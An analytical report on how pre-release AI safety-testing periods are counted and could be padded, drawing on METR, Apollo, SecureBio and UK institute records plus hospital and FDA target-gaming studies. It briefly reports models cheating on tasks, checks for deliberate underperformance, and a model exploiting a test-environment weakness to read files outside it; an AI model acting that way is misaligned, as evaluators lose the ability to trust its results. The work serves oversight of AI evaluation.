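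The end of the period is a little clearer. Companies must submit a safety report before they release a model, and that report should cover external evaluations, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Tests that finish after the company submits the report cannot inform it, although the company must update the report as risks change. The useful period therefore ends some time before release, and a figure that runs to the release date will include a few days that were too late to inform the submitted report.

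A testing period can even run past the release. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o, which miclchen quotes, outside testers had access to various versions of the model from early March until late June 2024. OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May, so only about two and a half of those almost four months came before the public had the model. Readers can work this out because OpenAI gave the dates, but they couldn't do so from a summary that gave only the total.

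METR's work on GPT-5 shows that whether a developer meets a 20-day standard can depend on which days are counted. METR received its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025, the day the EU code was published. It shared preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. METR's access lasted 20 business days if counted to the day before release, which just meets the recommendation, but only 17 if counted to the preliminary results. The code does not specify which count to use. The 20-day period was also the longest documented among the recent models on miclchen's list.

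Anthropic's 14-day wait starts "after training", which could mean after the main training finishes or after the last of the small adjustments developers often make late in the process. If it starts after the main training, the company could keep fine-tuning the model throughout the wait. If it starts after the last adjustment, any later change would restart the 14 days. As reported, the commitment also seems to leave out checkpoints from the middle of training, some of which might already be good enough to help with research.

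annawang's rule largely avoids both problems. Nobody can file the hash of weights that do not exist yet, so the count for the final version can't begin before there is a final version. Sharing a weak checkpoint a month early would start the count for that checkpoint and no other. Further training produces new weights with a new hash, and the developer has to wait again before using them.

Of the three starting points in the post, the first checkpoint would be the easiest to exploit and the final one the hardest. Using a "sufficiently similar" checkpoint is a compromise that spares developers from starting again after a trivial change, but somebody has to decide what is similar enough. OpenAI and its critics disagreed about this in April 2025.

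### Which version of the model counts

The EU Code does not tie the 20 days to the final version. In its glossary, "model" generally means all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and versions in wide use. Under the Code, evaluation teams should also get the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a "helpful-only" one, which the developer has not trained to refuse requests.

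This makes sense for measuring dangerous capabilities. A tester who wants to know whether a model can explain how to make a pathogen more infectious will learn little from a version that refuses to discuss it. But the public never receives the helpful-only version, so time spent testing it does not count as final-version time. A developer that cared only about that number would have a reason to shorten some of the most informative tests.

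The code doesn't specify how to divide the 20 days between versions, so a developer could provide 18 days with an unprotected version and two with the finished product, and still have provided 20. A separate appendix partly makes up for this by requiring tests of the safeguards themselves, including attempts to get around them. The more the company relies on the safeguards, the more thorough those tests must be. Two days would be hard to defend if the safeguards were the main reason for calling a dangerous model safe, but the 20-day figure would not help settle whether the tests were thorough enough.

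An early, weak checkpoint is a harder case. It is not among the most advanced versions once a better one exists, and few people use it, so a strict reader would exclude days spent testing it. But the glossary allows the meaning of "model" to vary with the context, and a company could reply, sometimes correctly, that early tests had helped it assess the risk of the finished model.

The waiting periods apply to certain models rather than to certain tests. Anthropic's covers models that advance the frontier. Amodei's legal version, as Parekh summarizes it, would cover frontier models that are significantly more capable. Anthropic presumably decides what counts as an advance for its voluntary wait. To avoid a wait, a company could release a series of modest improvements and deny that any one of them was significant.

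annawang tries to prevent this by comparing each checkpoint with the last model that completed its wait. If the developer skips the wait for several small improvements, the gap keeps growing until the rule applies. It then applies to the whole model family, including checkpoints from the middle of training. A developer that wrongly claimed to be exempt would face a penalty, while models below a certain level of capability would be free of the rule altogether. In an emergency, the auditor could let a company use one named checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident, such as a harmful model that is already causing damage.

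In the post, annawang also considers a stricter rule that would stop a developer from training the next checkpoint until the wait for the current one was over, but rejects it for two reasons. The first is that developers would respond by submitting fewer checkpoints for testing. Campbell warned about this kind of harmful response to a measure, and here a rule meant to increase testing would give testers less to examine. The second is that research would continue during the pause, so capabilities might jump once training resumed.

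### Idle days and slow connections

All three waiting periods count idle days. This hardly matters for Anthropic's wait and Amodei's proposal, because a model that sits unused for two weeks is not speeding up research. It matters more for annawang's wait, which is meant to allow time for testing. annawang expects the developer to test during the wait, but under the proposed wording a developer could file a hash, do nothing for ten days and then start using the model throughout the company.

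An auditor needs only two dates to check a wait measured in calendar days. The post mentions an alternative, in which the wait lasts until the developer has met some condition. If that condition were completing an agreed set of tests, idle days would bring the developer no closer to using the model. But the developer would then want the tests to be short and easy.

The EU Code guards against idle time better than its most-quoted number would on its own. Companies promise evaluators enough time to do the work competently, and a month in which the evaluator could not use the model would not meet that promise. The number is also just one item on a list of resources. Companies must provide enough computing power for long, simultaneous and repeated test runs, along with engineers who can fix software faults that make a model look weaker than it is. The Code mentions rate limits, which cap how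 much a tester can use a model in a given time, among the things a company may need to adjust to see what the model can do.

Testers who kept reaching their usage limits, like those who spoke to Axios, would therefore have grounds for complaint under the code even if they had the model for 20 business days. But outsiders rarely learn about such limits. Companies have to give the EU's AI Office a detailed description of their evaluations if it asks, but the summary they publish needs only a high-level account of the results and safeguards. A company can put "20 business days" in a press release much more easily than a record of computing budgets and rate limits, and readers will probably remember the number.

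If a law made every company wait before releasing a model, a long gap before release would no longer distinguish careful companies, as in the causal variant of Goodhart's law. The wait might still be worth requiring, because it would give testers time with a finished model.

### What waiting costs

Developers have more reason to look for loopholes in a rule that slows them down a lot. Gould and Bostock estimated the delay from waiting with the AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI progress might accelerate. In that model, a 14-day wait delays superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 37 days, and a 60-day wait delays it by 126 days. The total delay is longer than a single wait, presumably because developers have to wait again for each new frontier model. Researchers can keep working with the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly worse,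 and this limits the total delay.

Gould and Bostock mean this as a criticism. Amodei argued in an earlier essay that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, and 126 days is only about a third of a year. The same figure is fairly reassuring for a developer deciding whether to comply.

A rough calculation supports the idea that each wait currently delays Anthropic only a little. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times. If the company lost all of that help for 14 days, it would make about seven days' worth of progress and fall a week behind. But it loses only the extra help the new model would give over the previous one, so each wait should set it back by well under a week. The delay would be longer if a new model were far better than the one before, which is also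 when Anthropic would be most tempted to make an exception.

Waiting hurts a company more when its rivals don't wait too. Constantin reports that Amodei called a separate six-week delay in starting to train Anthropic's next model "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. By that standard, 14 days is noticeable but tolerable, while a company that waited 60 to 90 days alone could lose most of its lead. This is a good reason to require the longer wait of every company by law, and it may explain why Anthropic's own wait is so much shorter than the one Amodei recommends. The Straits Times attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors.

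The 14-day wait is also much cheaper than holding back a finished product, because the company can keep selling its existing models and the wait does not in itself prevent it from releasing the new one. Anthropic has separately paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the software that detects misuse. That pause probably costs it far more. A company that wanted to look careful as cheaply as possible would delay research use of a model rather than its sale.

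### The five counts compared

The same events count very differently under different texts. In the invented release from the previous section, the evaluator received checkpoint A on day 0, checkpoint B on day 20 and the final version on day 26, and the release was on day 28. Without public holidays, 28 calendar days contain 20 business days, so the access period matches the 20 given in both the EU code and AEF-1, even though the evaluator had the final version for only two days.

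If training ended on day 26, a company with Anthropic's policy could use the model for research on its successors from day 40. Under Amodei's proposed law, it would have to wait until sometime between day 86 and day 116. Under annawang's rule, with a ten-day wait and each version's hash filed on the day the evaluator received it, staff could use A from day 10, B from day 30 and the final version from day 36. As worded, the rule covers only internal use, but lawmakers would presumably not allow a public release on day 28 if the company's own staff could not use the model until day 36.

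| Text | When the count starts | When it stops | Which version counts | Whether idle days count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code: at least 20 business days for most evaluations | No fixed day; could be the start of preparation or first access | No fixed day; in practice before the company submits its safety report, which precedes release | All versions that together create the risk, including those with few safeguards | Unclear; preparation and analysis count, and the time must be enough for competent work |
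| AEF-1, as quoted by miclchen: at least 20 business days "often necessary" | No day given in the quoted sentence | No day given in the quoted sentence | Substantially novel systems, with no particular version named | Unclear; the time covers all stages of an evaluation |
| Anthropic's voluntary wait: 14 days | End of training | 14 days later | Any model that advances the frontier | Yes, since the purpose is to slow AI research |
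| Amodei's proposed law: 60 to 90 days | End of training | 60 to 90 days later | Frontier models that are significantly more capable | Yes, for the same reason |
| annawang's proposal: 10 days at first, perhaps rising to 90 | When the developer files the checkpoint's hash with an auditor | After the set number of calendar days | The exact checkpoint with that hash | Yes, although the developer is supposed to be testing |

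## What system cards and evaluators' reports show

Dates in system cards and evaluators' reports show how much the length of a test depends on who counts the days and when they start counting. For one OpenAI model from November 2025, the same timeline could be counted as anywhere from two to 15 days of testing.

Many of the dates come from miclchen's tally of access times, which includes the relevant lines from each document. Eight of its 13 entries are for OpenAI, four for Anthropic and one for Google DeepMind. The tally leaves out releases without a published figure, so it can't show what is typical. Below, lengths calculated from dates exclude the first day, so 1 June to 8 June is seven days.

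### Two days or 15

The most detailed timeline is in METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model. METR describes its evaluation as taking two weeks. It received an early checkpoint on 4 November 2025 and another on 7 November. On 11 November OpenAI told METR to treat the second checkpoint as final. The next day OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and said METR should ideally rerun its evaluations. METR sent OpenAI a draft on 14 November and, according to METR's list of reports, published the report on 19 November.

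"Two weeks" fits the 15 days from first access to publication better than the ten days from first access to draft. The time METR had with the final version is harder to determine. METR had the final checkpoint from 7 November, learned that it was final on the 11th, and received a bug notice on the 12th that gave it reason to doubt its earlier results. The draft came seven, three and two days after those dates. METR says that its results come from after the bug notice unless it mentions an early checkpoint. Some of those tests may have run after the draft, so the useful period could have been as long as a week.

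The early checkpoint turned out to be useful, so calling this a two-day test would be as misleading as calling it a 15-day one. METR's staff read many of the checkpoint's failed attempts and identified seven faulty tasks, some with ambiguous instructions and some that needed tools the model did not have. When METR excluded those tasks, its estimate of the length of task that the final checkpoint could complete half of the time rose from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. At least in this case, early access helped with the later tests instead of using up time that they needed.

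The repeated tests also support OpenAI's argument that automation lets testers do more in less time, because they show how much work can fit into a few days. METR used an AI monitor to look for cheating in 385 attempts at its longer tasks. The monitor flagged 27 attempts, and staff confirmed cheating in 14 of those. METR also gave the model a larger budget for each attempt than in any earlier evaluation.

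Other parts of the work were less thorough. METR examined only 81 transcripts of the model's reasoning for signs that it was underperforming on purpose. It found none, but considered the sample too small for a confident conclusion. METR could see the reasoning only over a connection that came with no guarantee that OpenAI would delete the data, which may be one reason the sample was small. METR also could not complete a fair comparison between its own testing software and OpenAI's, which it blamed on its infrastructure. More time might have let METR examine more transcripts, but it would not necessarily have fixed the connection or the infrastructure.

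METR spent some of the two weeks seeking answers from OpenAI to questions it could not answer by using the model. On 5 November it asked, among other things, whether training had put pressure on the model to hide its reasoning. OpenAI answered the most critical questions five days later. METR's conclusions depended on these answers, which it did not verify independently.

### When developer and evaluator give different figures

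OpenAI and METR gave different lengths for the same testing of o3 and its smaller relative o4-mini, which OpenAI released in April 2025. OpenAI's system card gives 15 days, while METR's report, as miclchen quotes it, gives "only three weeks". Both figures may be right, since three weeks contain 15 working days, but OpenAI did not specify which kind of days it meant. If it meant calendar days, METR's figure is 40% longer.

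OpenAI published the lower figure, although it could have quoted METR's to make its testing look longer. *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, Briefly's summary of a TechCrunch report, quotes METR as saying it did the work in "a relatively short time" and used only simple software to run the model. METR expected that more elicitation would produce higher scores.

It is also unclear which version METR tested. In its system card, OpenAI describes METR's work as an evaluation of earlier checkpoints, but also says that outside assessors received both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. METR may have received the candidates too late to use them, or the general statement may not have applied to every assessor. OpenAI's account of outside testing gives no durations for the other assessors, including Apollo Research and the British and American government institutes.

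Testing time can also be overstated by counting tests of an earlier model with a similar name. ARC Prize, which runs a reasoning benchmark, tested o3-preview in December 2024. OpenAI later confirmed that the o3 it released in April 2025 was a different model, which could interpret images as well as text. ARC Prize was measuring capability, not safety, but counting from its test would add about four months to o3's apparent testing time.

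OpenAI and METR give matching accounts of METR's access to GPT-4.5. OpenAI's system card, as quoted by miclchen, says that METR had access to an earlier checkpoint for seven days. METR's post, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *METR’s GPT-4.5 pre-deployment evaluations*, says that access began a week before release. Neither mentions METR testing the final version, so METR may have had no time with it. METR called its evaluations preliminary and ran them with software it had tuned for a different model, o1. It concluded that GPT-4.5 was unlikely to pose large risks, but it based this mostly on what it already knew about models of that generation and only in small part on the seven days of access. It did not think its tests were enough to rule such risks out.

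METR's figure of three weeks for GPT-5 is consistent with the 22 days up to its preliminary results. OpenAI could instead have counted up to the release and advertised four weeks, though miclchen notes that it is unclear whether METR still had access in the fourth week.

Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, said that increased access and better methods had allowed a more meaningful evaluation of GPT-5 than of past models, according to Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*. OpenAI says that it gave several organisations direct access to GPT-5's reasoning and let those testing biological and hacking risks use versions with and without safeguards. The whole improvement therefore shouldn't be credited to METR having three weeks to test GPT-5 rather than the seven days it had for GPT-4.5.

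The amount of testing also depends on the size of the team. Microsoft's testers spent "several weeks" attacking various checkpoints of GPT-5, with more than 70 experts taking part. This testing was not independent, since Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor, as miclchen points out. But it may have involved more hours of work than many outside evaluations with longer access periods.

### Anthropic's models and Apollo's decision

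The UK AI Security Institute received an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025, seven days before Anthropic launched the model. According to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), the institute and Apollo Research each had less than a week to evaluate it. Both figures can be correct if the institute stopped testing before launch day, as it probably had to for Anthropic to include its findings in the system card. Anthropic acknowledged that the evaluators had worked at "fairly short notice".

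The institute began testing Claude Opus 4.5 on 13 November 2025 and continued for eight days. The model launched 11 days after testing began. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had a one-week window that included "at least 2–3 days of red-teaming", which means attacking the model to find weaknesses. This is one of the few published figures that separate the testing window from the work done in it. The American testers may have spent the remaining four or five days on other kinds of test or on interpreting results.

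Claude Opus 4.6 is the clearest example of how little an access period can reveal. Anthropic launched the model on 5 February 2026. The UK institute had three working days with it, and the American centre again had a week. Apollo received one checkpoint on 24 January, 12 days before the launch, and a second on 26 January. The system card does not give the length of Apollo's access, and Apollo has indicated that it had less than 12 days to test.

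Apollo then declined to give a formal assessment. According to the passage miclchen quotes, Apollo expected that developing the necessary experiments would take "a significant amount of time". A company could truthfully say Apollo had first seen the model 12 days before launch, and many readers would assume Apollo had reached a conclusion.

Only eight of the 12 days between the first checkpoint and the launch were working days, because 24 January was a Saturday. If Apollo had received the EU code's 20 business days, it could have continued its work until 20 February. The episode suggests that the available time was too short for the experiments Apollo wanted to run. It does not prove that Anthropic rushed Apollo, because it is unclear whether Apollo asked for more time or decided that its staff's time was better spent on other work.

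It is also poor evidence of padding, because Anthropic reported Apollo's decision in its own system card. A company trying to make the testing look impressive would have had good reason to leave the decision out.

### The newest releases

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives five dates for a single evaluation. SecureBio received access on 26 October 2026 and sent OpenAI preliminary findings on 30 October. SecureBio received updated launch-candidate configurations on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November. SecureBio first had access 22 days before the release, 18 days before its final report and four days before its preliminary findings.

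The most important result came in the first four days. SecureBio tested whether the model would help users evade the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. A variant without OpenAI's biological classifiers, which are separate filters around the model, refused only 2.1% of the requests, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request, even without the classifiers. The variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout. SecureBio still considered the model's own refusals important because attackers may get past the classifiers, and OpenAI may switch them off for trusted users.

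After the first findings, OpenAI needed time to change the model's behaviour, and SecureBio needed time to test the change. The repair was probably worth more than another week of tests on the faulty variant, though someone counting only testing hours might dismiss part of the week between 30 October and 6 November as idle.

SecureBio's report also shows that testing time depends on what counts as the final version. All the variants SecureBio tested had the same underlying checkpoint but different safeguards. If OpenAI released those same weights, SecureBio had the final weights for all 22 days. But it received the launch-candidate configurations only 11 days before release, and the model's refusals had changed completely by then. The 22 days are probably the better figure for a test of biological knowledge, but 11 is much more accurate for a test of safeguards.

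SecureBio says it aims to follow AEF-1, which recommends 20 business days for substantially novel systems. It had 15 business days before its final report, not subtracting any public holidays. The recommendation may not have applied, because SecureBio found mixed changes in biological capability and no distinct jump. But nobody could be sure of this until SecureBio had done much of the testing.

The record for other recent models is less complete. SecureBio tested two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. Miclchen lists this as eight days, counting both the first and the last, but the quoted passage doesn't show how SecureBio divided them between the checkpoints. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol describes in detail how METR examined the model, but not how long it took. The record for GPT-4.5 shows how long the testing took, but not how it was done.

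AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the UK institute tested both models on a simulated company network with their hacking safeguards disabled. The abstract gives no dates for the institute's access to the models. A spokesperson said that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

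*Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to let the institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before launch, so the institute's access period was zero. ITPro reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out. The model did have some outside testing, though. Anthropic says that an external partner saw it exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files outside that environment. One evaluator's access period, whether zero or long, therefore cannot represent the whole testing programme.

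METR's list of evaluation reports has no entry for GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 or Google's Gemini 4, but METR may still have had access to them. Anthropic says that METR tested Mythos 5, which is not on the list either. METR has also carried out two rounds of broader risk assessments in 2026, from February to March and from August to October. If such assessments increasingly replace reports on single models, outsiders may have fewer dates to compare, even while evaluators learn more about the companies.

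### What the dates leave out

In these records, evaluators often received early checkpoints, including those of GPT-4.5, o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI says it has supported independent evaluations of early checkpoints since the launch of GPT-4 in March 2023, two years before the Financial Times report made testing times a public issue. So sharing early checkpoints is not by itself a sign that a developer is responding to public attention.

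Idle time is much harder to find. The timeline for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows when messages and checkpoints arrived, but not which days METR's staff worked. The one-week window for Opus 4.5 is more informative because it gives a minimum number of days for one type of test. In most other cases, a reader can calculate a gap between the results and the release but not tell what anyone did during it.

The date on an evaluator's report is a poor substitute for the missing information. METR published its report on GPT-4o in August 2024, nearly three months after the model's launch. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 in February 2025, but METR's report on it didn't appear until April, even though METR had done most of the reported work in one week. Treating the publication date as the end of testing would make that week look like well over a month.

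Charnock and colleagues recommend looking at time separately from two other aspects of access: what an evaluator can do with the model and what the developer tells the evaluator. In their review of published evaluations, they found that external evaluators typically had "days rather than weeks". They also describe access as inconsistent and much of the information as impossible to verify. These findings match the cases here fairly well, although METR's work on GPT-5 and SecureBio's on GPT-6.2 Astra lasted longer.

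Any average is suspect because some figures are missing. Developers may disclose a testing period because they are proud of it, while evaluators may mention one to warn readers that it was short, as METR appears to have done with its "only three weeks" for o3. Evaluators may also need permission to publish their dates, since OpenAI's contracts make their terms confidential. It is therefore hard to know whether the published periods are longer or shorter than the unpublished ones.

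### What a pattern of gaming would look like

The most suspicious pattern would be access periods that rise from one release to the next while time with the final version stays flat. Suppose a developer gives the same evaluator access for 14, 21, 28 and 35 days before four successive releases, but always provides the final version four days before launch. The share of the access period spent with the final version would fall from 29% to 11%. The developer could announce that testing time had more than doubled, although the evaluator would still have only four days with the final version.

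An honest company could produce the same figures. If customers or rivals effectively fix the launch date, and training finishes just before it, the company can give evaluators more time only by letting them start sooner. The number of days they spent actively testing would help to distinguish this from padding. If it rose from six to 15 over the four releases, evaluators were probably making good use of the earlier start. If it stayed at six, the developer had added three weeks to the reported period without adding any testing. The case for padding would be stronger still if the evaluator had not asked for the early checkpoints and the company publicised only the total.

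The longest run of comparable dates comes from METR's evaluations of OpenAI models.

| Release | First access to release | First access to end of tests or first findings | Final-version time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | 9 days | 6 days | No date in miclchen's tally |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | 7 days | Up to 7 days | None mentioned |
| o3, April 2025 | No start date in miclchen's tally | 15 days or three weeks | Unclear |
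| GPT-5, August 2025 | 28 days | 22 days | No date in miclchen's tally |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | 15 days, counted to METR's publication | 10 days | 12 days to publication, or 7 to the draft |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | No dates in METR's report | No dates in METR's report | METR had the final version, but gives no dates |

METR's access rose from seven days for GPT-4.5 to 28 for GPT-5, which could be half of the suspicious pattern. The other half can't be checked because the final-version dates are missing. But METR's working time also rose, from a week at most to about three weeks, and Barnes thought the evaluation had improved. The longer access therefore looks much more like additional testing than padding.

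The period then fell by almost half, to 15 days, for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, after the newspaper report had drawn attention to testing times. A developer determined to keep the number high would probably not have allowed that. METR regarded the model as an incremental improvement on GPT-5, so a shorter evaluation may have been reasonable. The table cannot show whether the attention changed OpenAI's conduct, because it has dates for only two releases after the newspaper report and those models differ greatly.

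Anthropic's record with the UK institute doesn't show rising access either. The institute began testing Opus 4.5 eleven days before launch, had three working days with Opus 4.6 and had no early access to Mythos 5.1. These are selected releases and don't show a steady decline, since ITPro reports that the institute had access to Mythos 5. Still, they give more reason to worry that the institute gets too little access than that its access is being exaggerated.

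SecureBio's figures for OpenAI rise from eight days with GPT-5.5 to 22 with GPT-6.2 Astra. Part of the increase comes from comparing different periods, because the eight days cover SecureBio's assessment and the 22 run to release. The GPT-6.2 Astra figure is 18 days when measured to the final report. That is still more than double the GPT-5.5 figure, but SecureBio used the time to find a fault, report it and test the repair. To apply the test for gaming properly, a reader would also need to know when the final version of GPT-5.5 arrived and how many days SecureBio worked on each model.

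## What happened when other times and scores became targets

Nobody has documented an AI developer inflating its safety-testing time, but hospitals, drug regulators and accountants have worked under published time targets, and researchers have measured how they responded. The hospital and drug targets set a maximum time, so the people under pressure wanted to record an early finish, whereas a developer that wanted to look careful would want to record an early start. AI companies have also competed for public scores, which gives more direct evidence of how they behave when outsiders watch a number.

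### Four hours in an English emergency department

In the early 2000s the British government set targets for hospitals in England, published each hospital's results, and made managers more likely to lose their jobs if the results were poor. One target limited the time patients spent in an accident and emergency department to four hours. The reported share of patients who stayed longer than that fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% between April and June 2004 (Bevan and Hood, 2006, *What's Measured Is What Matters*).

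Officially, hospitals dealt with 96% of patients within four hours in 2004–05, but only 77% of patients in a national survey said they were dealt with that quickly. People can misjudge how long they waited, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap of 19 percentage points. The survey figure had risen from 69% two years earlier, so hospitals seem to have improved their service but exaggerated how much.

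Bevan and Hood describe several ways hospitals met the target. Departures peaked at the four-hour mark. Some hospitals brought in extra staff or cancelled operations for the weeks in which the government measured performance. Others kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. A related target required hospitals to find a bed within 12 hours for anyone they admitted as an emergency, and some met it by putting trolleys in hallways and counting them as beds.

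Queuing ambulances outside a hospital closely resembles sharing a weak checkpoint early, since both change when the count begins without changing the work. The queue also did harm, because the waiting ambulances could not answer other calls.

Ambulance services also had a target, which was to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Inspectors found evidence that a third of the services had "corrected" their response times. A graph of these times shows a spike at eight minutes, where accurate records would show a gradual decline. Services differed in when they started the clock and which calls they counted. The share of emergency calls they classed as life-threatening ranged from less than 10% to more than half.

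In the worst of these cases, a major hospital really did meet its waiting-time target for new eye patients, but it did so by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, in which effort moves to the measured task, predicts this kind of harm. A developer could do something similar by moving its own safety staff from monitoring released models to supporting a longer outside test.

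Much of the data came from the hospitals that the government was rating, and nobody audited it systematically, a gap that Bevan and Hood call an "audit hole". They therefore could not say how common gaming was, although the studies they cite found it in 7% to 33% of organisations. They also suggest that ministers may have preferred not to look, because better figures suited them too. A government that had promised longer AI testing would have the same reason not to check how many of the testing days were idle.

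### Whether patients gained

The target may still have saved lives. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019) studied 24.7 million visits to 184 English emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013. By then hospitals had to deal with 95% of patients within four hours. In 2011–12, a hospital that missed the target in any week paid a fine of about $300 for each patient who had stayed too long, more than twice the average payment for treating a patient.

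A graph of when patients left shows a huge spike just before four hours. Records from a large American hospital show no such spike. Every English hospital faced the target, and nobody had collected systematic data on waits before it began, so the researchers couldn't compare English hospitals with and without the target, or before and after it. Instead they used a method called bunching. They fitted a smooth curve to the parts of the graph that the target should not have affected, below three hours and above about six hours and 40 minutes, and continued the curve across the gap. The difference between the curve and the actual departures shows roughly how many patients hospitals hurried to meet the target.

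By this estimate, the target cut time in the department by 21 minutes, or 8%, for patients in the affected range. Those who would otherwise have stayed beyond four hours left 59 minutes sooner on average. The average for all patients fell by only seven minutes, because most would have left well before the limit.

The researchers then looked at deaths. Some patients who left just before four hours would otherwise have left later, and they tended to be more seriously ill, so the researchers had to adjust for this. After the adjustment, deaths within 30 days were 0.4 percentage points lower than expected, a fall of 14%. The effect faded to about 3% after a year. The journal version, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), reports the same figures of 21 minutes and 14%.

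Hospitals still distorted their decisions to meet the target. They admitted about 12% more of the affected patients than they otherwise would have, but the extra admissions led to no significant increase in procedures or length of stay. Many of these patients seem to have been admitted just to end their recorded wait. The extra admissions raised the cost of treating the affected patients by about 5%. Gruber and his colleagues calculate that the policy cost roughly $43,000 per year of life saved, assuming that the benefit lasted a year and brought no later costs.

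The shorter waits, rather than the extra admissions, seem to have saved the lives. Patients with the most serious conditions had the largest reductions in waiting and the largest falls in deaths, but their admissions rose no more than other patients' did. When wards were crowded, hospitals admitted fewer extra patients, yet the effect on deaths stayed about the same.

The estimate depends on hospitals not choosing which patients to hurry. Gruber and colleagues tested this by comparing the hurried patients with others who would have waited as long. The two groups were similar in age and in how often they had come by ambulance, but the hurried group included slightly more women and had somewhat worse medical histories. The researchers argue that the worse histories, if anything, make the estimated benefit too small. Their method takes as given the extra staff and computer systems that hospitals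 had acquired since the target began, so it measures only the effect of the incentive. According to Open Forum, a study of 16 hospitals in Australia found that a four-hour rule reduced overcrowding, but its effect on deaths within 30 days remained unsettled.

The two English studies cover different periods, which probably explains part of the contrast between them. By 2011 many hospitals had software that tracked each patient's wait in real time. Gruber and his colleagues checked for false records by examining the last digit of each waiting time, because the digits 0 to 9 should appear about equally often if nobody is adjusting the figures. Fewer than 1% of records looked wrong. The test would not detect time patients spent waiting in an ambulance outside, because the clock started when they entered the department. But the data on deaths came from national records that hospitals did not control,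 and altered waiting times alone could hardly produce the pattern the researchers found.

A target can do good even when people game it, at least if they cannot meet it by gaming alone. To meet their target, English hospitals had to get many patients out of the department sooner. An access-period target would require much less of a developer, which could add a month by sending out a checkpoint it already had. The hospital results support a target for AI testing only if meeting it forces someone to do more testing.

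### Drug reviews against the clock

In 1992 the US Congress allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves new medicines, to charge drug companies fees in return for faster decisions. By 2008 the agency was promising to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months, or six months for priority drugs. No law required it to meet these deadlines. But according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, Congress had linked renewal of the fees to the agency's performance, and the fees paid for about half of the $680 million annual cost of reviews.

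Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) asked whether the agency was rushing. They looked at 313 drugs approved between 1993 and 2004, including 97 approved in the last two months before a deadline. Of those 97, 14% later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" label, the agency's strongest warning, compared with 3% of the other 216.

The agency said its own records of approval times differed from the study's. Janet Woodcock, its director of drug evaluation, said that the deadlines were guidelines and that staff would not approve a drug before they were ready. Daniel Carpenter, a professor of government at Harvard and the study's lead author, conceded that nobody could point to a particular drug and say that two more months would have made the difference.

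Carpenter published corrected figures that July, along with the raw data and a 151-page memo. He admitted missing four or five black box warnings, but said many were missing from the agency's records as well. In the new figures, 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline had severe problems, compared with 5% of 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. The corrections reduced the ratio between the two rates from more than four to about three. The percentages represent about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, so moving a few drugs between the groups could change the result considerably.

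The most convincing evidence in a later study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), is the timing of approvals. Under the six-month deadline, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to win approval in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month its chance had fallen nearly twelvefold. Before the deadlines existed, approvals did not pile up in the sixth month. Standard drugs first had a 12-month deadline, and their approvals surged in month 12. When the deadline moved to ten months in 1997, the surge moved to month ten, which is hard to explain on medical grounds.

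The same study found that the odds of a later black box warning were about 3.3 times as high for drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were about 6.9 times as high. Carpenter and colleagues allowed for the disease each drug treated, its priority status, how many earlier drugs treated the same disease, and the company's experience. They suggest that the deadlines cut short the final discussions about a drug's label and how to manage its risks.

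In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reply that the study omitted obvious confounding variables and that its data contained several clear errors. When they reanalysed the question with corrected data, the link between time limits and later safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an economist at the agency, so he had an interest in the answer, but that does not make the criticism wrong. Reviewers might approve straightforward drugs well ahead of the deadline and spend longer on doubtful ones. Drugs approved near the deadline would then turn out worse even if nobody had rushed. But the comparison group includes drugs approved after the deadline, which should be among the most doubtful.

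Evidence from other dates gives Carpenter's side some support. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) found that approvals also surged before informal deadlines such as major national holidays, a pattern they call "desk-clearing". Drugs approved at those times had more adverse effects, including more deaths, and the link was strongest for the drugs that regulators had rushed the most. No fees depend on finishing before a holiday, so people may hurry to meet a prominent date even when there is no penalty for missing it.

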